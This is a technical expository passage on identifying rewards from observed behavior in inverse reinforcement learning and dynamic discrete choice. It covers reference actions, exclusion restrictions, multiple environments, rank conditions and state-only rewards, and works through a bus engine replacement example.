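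A good reference action is therefore one whose reward plausibly stays the same across states. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialized fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which readers decide after each episode whether to continue. Stopping has reward zero and ends the problem, so Q(s,stop) = 0 and the general formula reduces to V(s) = −log π(stop|s). If 5% of readers stop after some episode, the value of reaching that point is 3.00, and if 20% stop, it is 1.61.

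Lee and colleagues used the estimated rewards to simulate different pricing schemes and concluded that the platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free. Zero is a reasonable reward for leaving a story, but it could be wrong because readers who stop do something else with their time, and the alternatives may be better at some points in the story than at others, for example if people tend to read certain episodes on the train.

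### Reference actions in inverse reinforcement learning

Sinong Geng and colleagues brought the device into inverse reinforcement learning in 2020, under the name "anchor action". Their method is called DeepPQR, for policy, Q and reward, which it estimates in that order. According to van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, the first step can use any method that imitates the observed behavior. If that method also produces a reward, DeepPQR ignores it. The second step estimates the Q of the anchor action from

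Q(s,a₀) = r(s,a₀) + β E[Q(s′,a₀) − log π(a₀|s′) | s,a₀]

This is the recipe's first equation in another form, since V(s′) = Q(s′,a₀) − log π(a₀|s′), so the identification argument is the same as in econometrics. DeepPQR added finite-sample bounds on the estimation error and neural networks that can handle continuous states.

Kang and colleagues merged the steps into a single fitting problem. Their loss function for a candidate Q has two parts. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the observed actions, which determines the differences between Q values in each state. The second, computed only when the agent took the reference action, is the squared gap between Q(s,a₀) and r(s,a₀) + β E[V(s′)|s,a₀], which determines the level of Q in each state. They prove that only the true Q minimizes the sum, at least for states that the agent reaches.

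The second part is hard to compute because the data contain only one next state after each decision, not the average over next states. Using the observed V(s′) in place of the average inflates the squared gap by β² times the variance of V(s′), however much data there is. When the engine is good and keeping it is the reference action, this excess is 0.23 even at the true Q. Leaving the excess in the loss favors Q functions under which the next state matters too little. Kang and colleagues train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′), and subtract the estimated excess from the loss. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between improving ζ and improving Q, then computes the reward as Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), without estimating the transition probabilities.

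They tested it on a simulated bus company. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, the cost of running an engine each period equals its mileage, replacing it costs 5, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table shows the average percentage error in the estimated rewards when each bus is observed for 100 periods.

| Buses | GLADIUS | Rust's nested fixed point | IQ-Learn | Behavioral cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
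| 50 | 3.44 | 3.62 | 114.13 | 80.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 112.98 | 72.17 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 119.18 | 46.45 |

Behavioral cloning fits only the choice probabilities, so its large errors show that a good fit to behavior provides little information about the reward. IQ-Learn, an established inverse reinforcement learning method, does not ensure that its Q satisfies the Bellman equation. Behavioral cloning did about as well as GLADIUS when the task was only to imitate an expert in three standard control problems.

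GLADIUS's win over Rust's method is more surprising, because Rust's method was given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the costs. Kang and colleagues trace this result to the distribution of the data. Replacement resets the mileage to 1, so most observations have mileages from 1 to 5, and the error measure gives those the most weight. At mileage 10, where the sample of 1,000 buses contained no decision to keep the engine, GLADIUS estimated the reward of keeping it at −9.36 and Rust's method at −10.12. The true value was −10. GLADIUS's advantage in common states therefore does not extend to rare ones.

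The bigger advantage of GLADIUS is that it can handle very large state spaces. With 1,000 buses, the error was 1.24% with 2 irrelevant state variables added and only 11.35% with 100 added, although the number of possible states had grown to about 10¹³⁰. No method that lists the states could handle a problem of that size. But errors this small also depend on a correct reference reward, which the analyst knows in a simulation. If the assumed reward varied across mileages in the wrong way, the estimates would converge to the wrong values as more buses were observed.

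### Fixing an average instead

Some problems have no natural reference action, or the agent takes it too rarely for the data to say much about it. Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the restriction to a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = k(s)

The analyst chooses weights μ(a|s), which sum to 1 across the actions in each state, and a target k(s), and requires the weighted sum of rewards in state s to equal k(s). Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual normalization, which fixes the reward of a reference action. Equal weights with k = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero.

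They start from the trivial reward log π(a|s), which any good classifier can estimate from the observed choices, and then look for the shaping function that satisfies the restriction. Their method, GenPQR, treats μ as a policy and computes its Q for an agent who receives log π(a|s) − k(s):

Q_μ(s,a) = log π(a|s) − k(s) + β E[Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q_μ(s′,b) | s,a]

The normalized reward is Q_μ(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q_μ(s,b) + k(s). Its average under μ is k(s), as required, because the first two terms cancel when weighted by μ. Computing Q_μ means evaluating a given policy, a routine task in reinforcement learning that repeated regressions can solve.

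For the engine, five ways of settling the reward give five answers about how much more it pays to keep an engine now than to replace it:

| Restriction | Good engine | Worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing has reward 0 | 2.921 | 1.448 |
| Equal-weighted average is 0 | 2.494 | 0.593 |
| Reward is log π | 2.197 | 0 |
| Policy-weighted average is 0 | 2.024 | −0.347 |
| Keeping has reward 0 | 1.716 | −0.962 |

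The restriction on the policy-weighted average sets the manager's expected reward to zero in every state. Only the shocks then contribute to value, so V(g) is 4.81 and V(w) is 5.20, the discounted shock values calculated earlier for this policy. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that even the trivial reward is enough to compare any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. An analyst who only needs such comparisons can skip the normalization.

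Another advantage of an average is that the analyst can sometimes measure it. Suppose the bus company's accounts list average spending on buses with good engines and on buses with worn ones, but not what the manager decided in each case. If spending captures everything in the reward except the shocks, these averages estimate the policy-weighted reward in each state. The analyst can then use them as k(s) instead of setting k(s) by convention. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest medicine as an application, with historical outcomes under standard care as the benchmark.

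They simulated this idea on a problem with 20 actions, using one sample that recorded decisions and a separate one that recorded outcomes without actions. With 100 outcome trajectories, the second sample made no clear difference. With 5,000, it reduced the mean squared error of the rewards to 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR using a correct reference action and 2.253 for DeepPQR.

Measured averages do raise a problem of units that zero avoids, because zero is the same in any unit. Choices identify rewards only relative to the scale of the shocks, while the accounts are in dollars. To use a figure of $400 a month, the analyst has to know how many dollars one unit of reward is worth.

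GenPQR also uses data more efficiently than DeepPQR when both rely on the same reference action. DeepPQR learns the Q of that action only from transitions in which the agent took it, whereas GenPQR learns from all transitions. With 200 trajectories in which the reference action was rare, the mean squared error was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. Increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut reference observations from about 6,400 to 800 and raised DeepPQR's error above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. Both methods had a correct reference reward, so these results concern only estimation error.

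A rare reference action is a problem for the econometric method too. If an analyst estimated that the manager replaces good engines 12% of the time instead of 10%, V(g) would fall from 23.0 to 21.2, because the error enters every future period. The estimated reward of keeping a worn engine would fall from 1.45 to 1.28, although the data on worn engines had not changed. Confidence intervals for normalized rewards therefore have to account for error in the reference action's estimated probability.

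### Canonical forms for comparing two rewards

Machine learning researchers also normalize rewards to measure the distance between two of them, such as a learned reward and the one its designers intended. Subtracting one from the other is misleading because shaping alone can make them look very different. Researchers usually convert both rewards to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards related by shaping, and compare the results.

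Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2020, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It converts each reward r(s,a,s′) by subtracting the average reward in the current state and adding the discounted average reward in the next state, up to a constant. The averages use fixed distributions over states and actions that the analyst chooses, so EPIC needs no transition probabilities. The distance between two rewards then depends on the correlation between their converted versions.

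STARC (standardised reward comparison), which Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a family of measures that do use the transition probabilities. One of its canonical forms is

r(s,a) − V_μ(s) + β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V_μ(s′)

where V_μ is the value of following a fixed policy μ under r, without shocks. Its μ-weighted average is zero in every state, so it is the same normalization that GenPQR imposes when k = 0. If μ always picks the same action, it is the econometricians' reference action with reward zero. Here the choice of μ does not require a claim about anyone's preferences. It can change the measured distance between two rewards that differ, but not whether the distance is zero.

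EPIC and STARC can differ on whether two rewards are equivalent. STARC gives a distance of zero between the two engine rewards, one with replacing fixed at zero and the other with keeping fixed at zero, because they differ by shaping under the engine's transition probabilities. EPIC, with equal weight on every state, action and next state, puts them 0.62 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. EPIC removes only shaping terms that depend on the next state that occurs, whereas the engine rewards differ by a term averaged over next states. STARC's distance is the relevant one if a reward will be used only in its original environment, but a distance of zero there does not guarantee that the rewards are equivalent in other environments.

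EPIC and STARC also ignore the scale of the reward, which is appropriate for agents who always choose the best action. But softmax choices depend on the scale, so both measures treat some rewards as equivalent even though they can be distinguished using choice data.

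## Exclusion restrictions and observation in several environments

To use a reference action, the analyst must know its reward in every state. An analyst who knows no payoffs may still have good reason to think that a payoff stays the same when something else changes. In the engine example, the cost of a replacement may not depend on the old engine's condition, so the analyst could assume that r(g,R) = r(w,R) without specifying the common value.

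That is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Replacing leads to a good engine from either state, so if the rewards are equal, Q(g,R) = Q(w,R). Since log π(R|s) = Q(s,R) − V(s),

V(g) − V(w) = log π(R|w) − log π(R|g) = log 0.5 − log 0.1 = log 5 ≈ 1.61

With this difference, Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same rewards as fixing both replacement rewards at zero did, except for their overall level.

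The assumption that r(g,R) = r(w,R) is an exclusion restriction because it excludes wear from the reward of replacement. Exclusion restrictions can also involve a separate variable that does not affect any reward.

### A variable that affects transitions but not rewards

Magnac and Thesmar measured how much choice data leave undetermined and investigated the "necessity and power of various identifying restrictions". Econometricians have since used exclusion restrictions to identify payoffs, beliefs and unknown discount factors.

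Suppose the bus company has a second depot in a hilly district, where a good engine that the manager keeps is always worn by the next period. Let z stand for the district. It affects how engines wear, and the analyst assumes that it does not affect the rewards. If z is permanent, the formula for the reward becomes

r(s,a) = log π(a|s,z) + V(s,z) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,z,a) V(s′,z)

The left side does not contain z, so the right side, which does, must have the same value for every z. Without the exclusion restriction, the left side would be r(s,z,a), and each district would be a separate problem with |S| undetermined values.

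Buses never change districts, so the soft Bellman equation for one district contains no values from the other. Each value of z is therefore a separate environment with its own transition probabilities, and the environments share one reward. Cao and colleagues prove a theorem for this setting, in which two agents have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors.

### When two environments are enough

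Mark everything in the second environment with a tilde. The formula gives the common reward once from each environment, and subtracting one version from the other eliminates it:

[v(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)] − [ṽ(s) − β̃ Σₛ′ p̃(s′|s,a) ṽ(s′)] = log π̃(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The right side is observable. There is one equation for each state-action pair, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values v(s) and ṽ(s). The number of equations therefore equals the number of unknowns when there are two actions and exceeds it when there are more.

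The overall level of the reward always stays open. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if nothing else does. Formally, whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − β̃ Σₛ′ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′) for all s and a,

at least one of them must be constant. The theorem states that if the environments are value-distinguishing, either no common reward fits both policies or the data identify the reward up to a constant.

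The proof uses the fact that any two solutions of a linear system differ by a solution of the same system with zeros on the right side. Here, the system with zeros is the equation in the definition, so it has only constant solutions. The value function is therefore known up to a constant, and the formula converts it into a reward.

In each environment, the rewards observationally equivalent to the true reward differ from it by potential-shaping terms. Two value-distinguishing environments share only constant shaping terms, so only the true reward and its constant shifts are consistent with behavior in both.

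### The second depot

The two rewards from the previous section, one with replacing fixed at zero and the other with keeping fixed at zero, imply the same choices at the first depot. At the second depot they do not:

| | First depot, either reward | Second depot, replacing has reward 0 | Second depot, keeping has reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a good engine | 10% | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| Replaces a worn engine | 50% | 39.1% | 57.0% |

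Say the records from the second depot show 12.8% and 39.1%. Replacing a good engine has the same consequences at both depots, so its equation is simply 0.1 [V(g) − Ṽ(g)] = log 0.128 − log 0.1. A good engine is therefore worth about 2.5 more at the first depot. By the same calculation for keeping a worn engine, a worn engine is worth about 2.0 more there. The equation for keeping a good engine is

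0.55 V(g) − 0.45 V(w) − Ṽ(g) + 0.9 Ṽ(w) = log 0.872 − log 0.9

Substituting the two unrounded differences again gives V(g) − V(w) = log 5 ≈ 1.61, but this time the analyst assumed nothing about the cost of replacement.

The same equations show that the depots are value-distinguishing. When their right-hand sides are set to zero, the first two equations imply that V and Ṽ are equal in both states, and the third reduces to 0.45 [V(w) − V(g)] = 0, so V and Ṽ must be the same constant.

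The equation for replacing a worn engine is left over. Combining it with the first two eliminates the unknown values and leaves a restriction on the observed choices:

log π(R|w) + 9 log π(R|g) − 10 log π(K|w) = log π̃(R|w) + 9 log π̃(R|g) − 10 log π̃(K|w)

Each side compares two plans for a manager with a worn engine: replacing the engine every period and never replacing it. Keeping a good engine is the only action whose consequences differ between the depots, and neither plan ever does this, so the difference in total reward must be the same at both. At the first depot it is −14.5, as calculated earlier. If the second depot's choices implied a different number, at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

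In general, a value-distinguishing pair of environments imposes |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 restrictions on the observed policies. A reference action imposes none, because for every policy there is a reward that fits it.

### When the variable changes over time

Many excluded variables are not permanent. Fuel prices, weather and regulations change, and people take likely changes into account. The formula then has to average over the next value of z as well:

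r(s,a) = log π(a|s,z) + V(s,z) − β Σ p(s′,z′|s,z,a) V(s′,z′)

where the sum runs over s′ and z′. The values of z are no longer separate environments, because V at one value of z depends on V at the others. The equations are still linear, and the analyst can still compare them across values of z to eliminate the reward. They identify the reward up to a constant if only constant functions D(s,z) make D(s,z) − β E[D(s′,z′)|s,z,a] independent of z for every s and a.

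Suppose a single depot randomly assigns each bus to a flat or a hilly route every period, with equal probability. Engines wear as before on each type of route, and replacing has reward zero. The manager replaces a good engine 8.9% of the time on the flat route and 15.1% of the time on the hilly one. A worn engine's prospects do not depend on the route, so the manager replaces it 43.7% of the time on both.

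The log odds of keeping a good engine are 0.597 higher on the flat route. Today's rewards are the same on both routes, so this difference must come from future value. The engine is 50 percentage points more likely to stay good on the flat route, which raises the log odds by 0.45 times the difference in value between a good and a worn engine, averaged over next period's routes. That difference in value is therefore 0.597/0.45 = 1.33.

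An analyst who mistook the routes for permanent environments would get 11.9 from the equations for the two depots. In this case the analyst could detect the mistake by checking the leftover restriction, because the difference between the two plans would be −16.9 on the flat route and −12.1 on the hilly one.

### When the environments are too similar

A value-distinguishing pair of environments can still be of little use. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of the result depends on how well conditioned the linear system is, which they propose measuring by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. Each singular value measures how strongly the system responds to changes in the unknowns in a particular direction. The smallest is always zero, because adding a constant to the values has no effect. If the second smallest is close to zero, some other change in the values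 hardly affects the choice probabilities, so a small error in those probabilities can produce a large error in the reward.

For the two depots, the ratio is about 18. If the chance that a good engine stays good at the second depot were 0.49 instead of zero, the pair would still be value-distinguishing, but the ratio would be about 375, and the last step of the calculation would divide by 0.009 instead of 0.45. If the analyst overestimates by one percentage point how often the second manager replaces good engines, solving the three equations in the original example gives a value of V(g) − V(w) that is about 1.7 too high, an error larger than the true value. With 0.49, the error would be about 60.

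Errors in the transition probabilities cause a further problem, because they can make identical environments look slightly different. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a safeguard. The analyst can conclude that the true environments identify the reward if the second smallest singular value of the estimated system exceeds

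ε √(2|A|) max(β, β̃)

where ε is an upper bound on the error in each estimated transition matrix, measured by its largest singular value. For the two depots, this allows an ε of up to 0.072. With 0.49 at the second depot, the limit falls to 0.003.

### A rank condition and its tests

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly because it refers to all possible functions. Rolland and colleagues replace it with an equivalent rank condition. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment and P̃ₐ the one in the second. For each action, they place I − βPₐ and I − β̃P̃ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix, and then stack the results for all actions. Two experts, meaning agents whose behavior the analyst observes, identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For the two depots, the rank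 is 3, as required. With n experts, the matrix must have rank n|S| − 1.

The condition often holds when environments differ in no special pattern. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. Rolland and colleagues note that Cao's group recovered the reward in a similar setup but did not check whether its own condition held.

Another experiment used a 10-by-10 grid on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent moved to a random neighboring square instead with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. The reward depended on the square and on the direction of movement, with penalties ranging from 0 (up) to 30 (right). The algorithm recovered the reward up to a constant.

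If the reward may depend on a variable that the agent cannot influence and that evolves independently of the rest of the state, such as the weather, observing more experts will not identify the reward up to a single constant. For example, adding 5 to every reward on windy days changes no choice, because no action can make windy days more frequent. As with the commuter on wet and dry days, this ambiguity affects welfare comparisons, but not predictions of behavior as long as the agent cannot influence the weather.

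An exclusion restriction removes this ambiguity because it rules out a separate constant for each value of the excluded variable. Rolland and colleagues added wind to their grid that pushed the agent an extra square in a random direction. The true reward did not depend on the wind, so the wind was an excluded variable in the econometric sense. The algorithm did not use this fact and allowed a separate reward for every combination of square and wind direction. Adding experts with different wind patterns narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and further experts did not narrow it.

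Another test used a standard model of corporate investment with 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity, which the firm cannot influence. The two experts faced productivity shocks of different sizes. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799, so 248 dimensions of the reward remained free. The independence of productivity accounts for only 20 of them. Others remain because changing only the size of the productivity shocks doesn't change how capital evolves, so shaping by a function of capital alone fits both experts.

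Assuming the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities (output, capital after depreciation, and investment) solved the problem. The corresponding matrix then had full rank, and the analyst could recover even the constant, because no weighted sum of these quantities equals a constant. Economists routinely make this kind of assumption. Rolland and colleagues cite Rust and Hotz and Miller, but they describe structural models as heavily parameterized and do not mention exclusion restrictions.

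### Agents who discount differently

The second expert can also work in the same environment with a different discount factor. In the extreme case, a manager at the first depot ignores the future, so this manager's log odds equal the differences in reward. If replacing has reward zero, the manager keeps a good engine 95% of the time and a worn one 81% of the time. If keeping has reward zero, the figures are 85% and 28%. We could therefore tell from this manager's records which of the two rewards is right.

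This comparison is less direct for managers who differ less. The more patient manager gives more weight to the future, so differences between their choices reveal how much each action contributes to it, provided the actions lead to different futures. Rolland and colleagues prove that two known, unequal discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking Pₐ − P_b, for one fixed action a and every other action b, has rank |S| − 1. The same condition determines whether a single agent's choices identify a reward that depends only on the state. The engine satisfies this condition, as does the grid without wind, where changing only the discount factor was enough to recover the reward.

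The analyst has to know both discount factors, which is difficult when the agents are people. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts with different planning horizons can reveal their discount factors as well as their rewards.

### What the analyst has to believe

The exclusion restriction and the assumption of a common reward lead to the same equations, but researchers defend them differently. An econometrician has to explain why z does not affect payoffs. That would be hard for the hilly district, because buses use more fuel on hills. If running a good engine there cost 0.3 more per period, an analyst who ignored this would estimate V(g) − V(w) at 2.28 instead of 1.61. The leftover restriction would still hold, because neither of the plans it compares ever keeps a good engine. Testing it can reveal a difference in the cost of running a worn engine, but not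 in the cost of running a good one, which is the only choice whose transition probabilities change.

A machine learning researcher has to explain why different agents should have the same reward. This is easy for copies of one robot, but not for two managers, one of whom may worry more about breakdowns. The agents' noise must also have the same scale, because otherwise their log probabilities are in different units. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one expert whose environment changes over time. This makes a common reward more plausible, but if the expert expects the changes, the equations for permanent environments no longer apply, as in the example of the bus routes.

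Both groups also assume that agents know the transition probabilities they face. Suppose the manager of the second depot has just arrived from the first and still believes that a good engine has an even chance of staying good. The manager then makes the same choices as before, 10% and 50%. The analyst, who knows how engines really wear there, concludes that a good engine is worth no more than a worn one, since the manager does nothing to adapt to the hills. The estimated reward is then log π(a|s), up to a constant, and the leftover restriction holds exactly. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption. Comparisons between environments rely on it heavily because the analyst treats every difference in behavior as a response to the true transition probabilities.

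Experiments can help with some of these problems, because an experimenter can change the transitions while leaving payments alone, explain the change to the subjects and give them time to learn. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied a learner that chooses the environments. Rawat and Rust describe such experiments as a luxury, and economists who study bus companies or car owners can rarely run them.

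### Rivals whose behavior varies

When firms compete, each firm's environment includes its rivals' behavior, which differs between markets. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, examine whether this variation can replace variation in the transition probabilities. They consider a firm whose payoff u(s,a,b) depends on its own action a and its rivals' actions b. The firm chooses before it knows b, so its choices depend on its payoff averaged over the rivals' likely actions.

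A change in the rivals' policy changes both the firm's chances of reaching each state and its expected payoff, so the two environments don't have a common reward. Shaping remains possible for the same reason that Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem holds under every transition law. If a shaping term is defined for each combination of s, a and b, its expected value adjusts automatically when the probabilities of b change. Liu and Lin prove that if u is unrestricted, removing this ambiguity requires at least two underlying transition laws p(s′|s,a,b), however many rival policies are observed.

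More transition laws cannot make up for too few rival policies either. If every market has the same mix of rival behavior, a payoff that is high when the rival enters and low when it stays out can look just like one that does not depend on the rival. Let M be the number of states and K the number of independent ways in which rivals' actions can affect the payoff. The analyst needs at least

(MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up,

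different rival policies. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, K is 2 and the minimum is three. Two suitable transition laws and this minimum number of policies are enough to identify payoffs up to a constant.

Restricting how rivals affect the payoff reduces these requirements. With three rivals and at least eight states, unrestricted payoffs require nine rival policies, but only five are necessary if the rivals' effects are additive. One transition law can then also suffice, because shaping would usually make the rivals' effects interact, which additivity rules out. If rivals affect the transitions but not the payoff, their policy is an excluded variable, and two different policies can be enough.

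Liu and Lin, who cite both the econometric theorems and those from inverse reinforcement learning, also show how weak this kind of identification can be. Entry probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies but provide very little information. If rivals' policies differ by at most η from a common baseline, the smallest relevant singular value is at most proportional to η when rivals' effects add up, and to η² when pairs of rivals interact. This is because rivals choose independently given the state, so the analyst can detect an interaction only when both rivals' probabilities change. With a tenth of the variation, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure additive effects equally well, and about 10,000 times as much for interactions between pairs. Adding transition laws does not change these rates.

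They applied the diagnostic to American Airlines' decisions to serve routes where Southwest Airlines is a rival. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter, so its behavior varied little. The system had rank 42 out of 48, so the data identified only some of the effects of Southwest's presence on American's payoff. Even for the best-measured effect, the confidence interval was 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's observed choices covered a range of only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

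## State-only rewards, finite horizons and other structural restrictions

An analyst with data from only one environment can still narrow down the reward by restricting its form. In machine learning, researchers often assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. For example, a delivery robot might earn a reward for being at its destination, however it got there. Econometricians more often assume that the reward stays the same over time or follows a formula with a few unknown parameters.

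### Does any state-only reward fit?

If the reward depends only on the state, two actions in the same state can differ only in where they lead, so their log probabilities must satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β [Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) − Σₛ′ p(s′|s,b) v(s′)]

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if a single function v solves this equation for every state and every pair of actions. Their formula then gives the same reward for every action in a state. There are |S|(|A| − 1) independent comparisons between actions but only |S| − 1 unknowns, because the overall level of v drops out, so the equation has no solution for most policies.

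No state-only reward fits the engine data. For a good engine, the equation is 2.20 = −0.45 [V(g) − V(w)], so V(g) − V(w) would have to be −4.88. For a worn engine, the even split between keeping and replacing requires a difference of 0. Any state-only reward would make the log odds of keeping a worn engine twice those of keeping a good one, so a manager who keeps 90% of good engines would keep 98.8% of worn ones.

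The restriction fails because it makes replacement free. A manager who preferred good engines and paid nothing to replace them would replace even good engines more than half the time, because only replacement guarantees a good engine next period.

When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution for v, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. This seems sensible if the mismatch is due to sampling error. In the engine example, this method gives V(g) − V(w) = −0.98, so worn engines appear to be worth more than good ones, and the manager appears to enjoy replacing them.

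### When a state-only reward is unique

If two state-only rewards imply the same policy, they differ by D(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) D(s′) for some function D. Since neither reward depends on a, the expected value of D in the next period must be the same for every action in a state. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if only constant functions have this property. The engine example satisfies Rolland and colleagues' equivalent rank condition, so a state-only reward would be unique up to a constant if one existed.

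With deterministic transitions, the analyst can check the condition on a graph. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. D must be equal at linked states, so the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Cao and colleagues use the following graph in another context:

| Current state | Possible next states |
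|---|---|
| A | B or C |
| B | A |
| C | B |

B and C are linked because both can follow A. A is linked to neither, because the agent can enter A only from B and can go nowhere else from B. With β = 0.9, adding 10 to the reward in A and subtracting 9 in B changes no choice, because the agent always moves from B to A one period later, when the discounted gain of 9 offsets the loss. If the agent could also stay in A, all three states would be linked.

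When transitions are random, links between states are not enough to identify the reward. Suppose that in every state one action leads to A, while the other leads to B or C with equal probability. All three states are linked, but the agent can never choose between B and C. Raising the reward in B by 1 and lowering it in C by 1 therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues extend the graph test only to environments in which each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. This example fails that condition because each state has two such actions and three possible next states.

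An analyst could keep the state-only restriction for the engine by adding last period's engine condition and decision to the state, so that the cost of a replacement is charged one period late. Any reward r(s,a) can be rewritten this way, so the restriction would no longer rule anything out. But the states that can follow a good engine would not be linked to those that can follow a worn one, and the reward would no longer be identified.

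### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

The linked-states condition comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who call it decomposability. In their method, known as AIRL, a classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to make this harder. The classifier scores each transition by

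f(s,s′) = g(s) + β h(s′) − h(s)

where g is supposed to capture the reward and h the shaping. Once the policy matches the expert's, the best classifier has f = log π(a|s). As Kang points out, this is the same information that econometricians get from the Hotz–Miller inversion.

The separation into g and h therefore depends on further assumptions. If the true reward is state-only and transitions are deterministic, log π(a|s) also equals r(s) + βV(s′) − V(s). Comparing this with f shows that h − V must be equal at all states that can follow s. If all states are linked, h equals V up to a constant, and g equals r up to a constant.

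Fu and colleagues also state a version of the theorem that does not require deterministic transitions. Its proof assumes that a function with the same average under two actions must be equal at all the possible next states, which is false in the example where one action leads to B or C. Cao and colleagues also criticize the definition of a link because it leaves the role of the choice of action unclear. If a single action with a random outcome can link two states, the condition can hold for an agent who has only one action and whose behavior reveals nothing. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports other cases that satisfy the condition but do not reveal the reward, and proposes a rank condition instead. *f-IRL* (2020), which predates these criticisms, reused the theorem for another algorithm and called the condition mild.

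Random transitions cause another problem for AIRL. The log probability of keeping a good engine is −0.105 whether or not the engine then wears out, but the score f differs between the two outcomes unless h(g) = h(w). According to Kang, a 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues replaces h(s′) with an estimate of its average. This removes the mismatch, but the reward is still identified only if the condition on averages holds.

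Fu and colleagues also claim a converse theorem, that when the true reward is state-only, any learned reward that implies the right policy under every transition law must be state-only too. This is true of rewards r(s,a). If all actions led to the same next state, the true reward would imply equal choice probabilities, so the learned reward could not differ between actions. But the theorem also covers rewards that depend on s′, where it conflicts with the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, because a state-only reward is no longer state-only after shaping.

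The experiments showed that restricting the reward could help when the environment changed. In a problem with 16 states, 4 actions and random transitions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. The version whose reward could also depend on the action found a shaped reward, and when the transition probabilities changed, it did only slightly better than random behavior. The theorem for deterministic transitions does not cover this problem, but the condition on averages probably held, because 48 comparisons between actions restricted a function of only 16 states.

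In another test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved the wall, and only state-only AIRL did so consistently. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Training with the learned state-only reward produced a crawling gait that scored 130, while training with the true reward scored 316. A policy copied from the original robot scored −59. When the environment did not change, however, the restriction could lower scores. On a simulated running cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction.

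For robots, a state-only reward is reasonable if the designer cares only about outcomes such as position or speed, but less reasonable if energy use or wear on the motors matters. It is rarely plausible for people, because actions such as buying a car or changing jobs involve expense or effort in themselves. That may be why this restriction plays little part in dynamic discrete choice.

### A known final period

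Suppose instead that the reward may depend on the action but stays the same over time, and that the agent knows when the problem will end. The policy then changes as the end approaches. Time acts like an excluded variable that affects future value but not the reward:

r(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + Vₜ(s) − β Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

Say the bus company will close on a known date, after which its buses are worthless. Replacing an engine has reward 0, keeping a good one 2.92 and keeping a worn one 1.45, as in the earlier calculation with replacement as the reference action. The manager then behaves as follows:

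| Periods left, including the current one | Replaces a good engine | Replaces a worn engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 43.4% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 50.0% |

No period follows the final one, so the log odds there equal differences in reward. One period earlier, the log odds of keeping a good engine are 0.59 lower because the manager also considers the next period. Dividing by 0.45 gives V(g) − V(w) = 1.31 for the final period. The formula then gives r(g,R) = r(w,R), which the analyst had to assume when using a reference action or an exclusion restriction. This drop in log odds should be twice as large for a worn engine, so the analyst can test the assumptions.

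Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result for deterministic transitions. For a given starting state, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so path frequencies identify differences between total rewards. Each total is a linear function of the rewards of single state-action pairs, with coefficients that count how often the path visits each pair. Identifying these rewards up to a constant requires enough different paths to solve the resulting equations.

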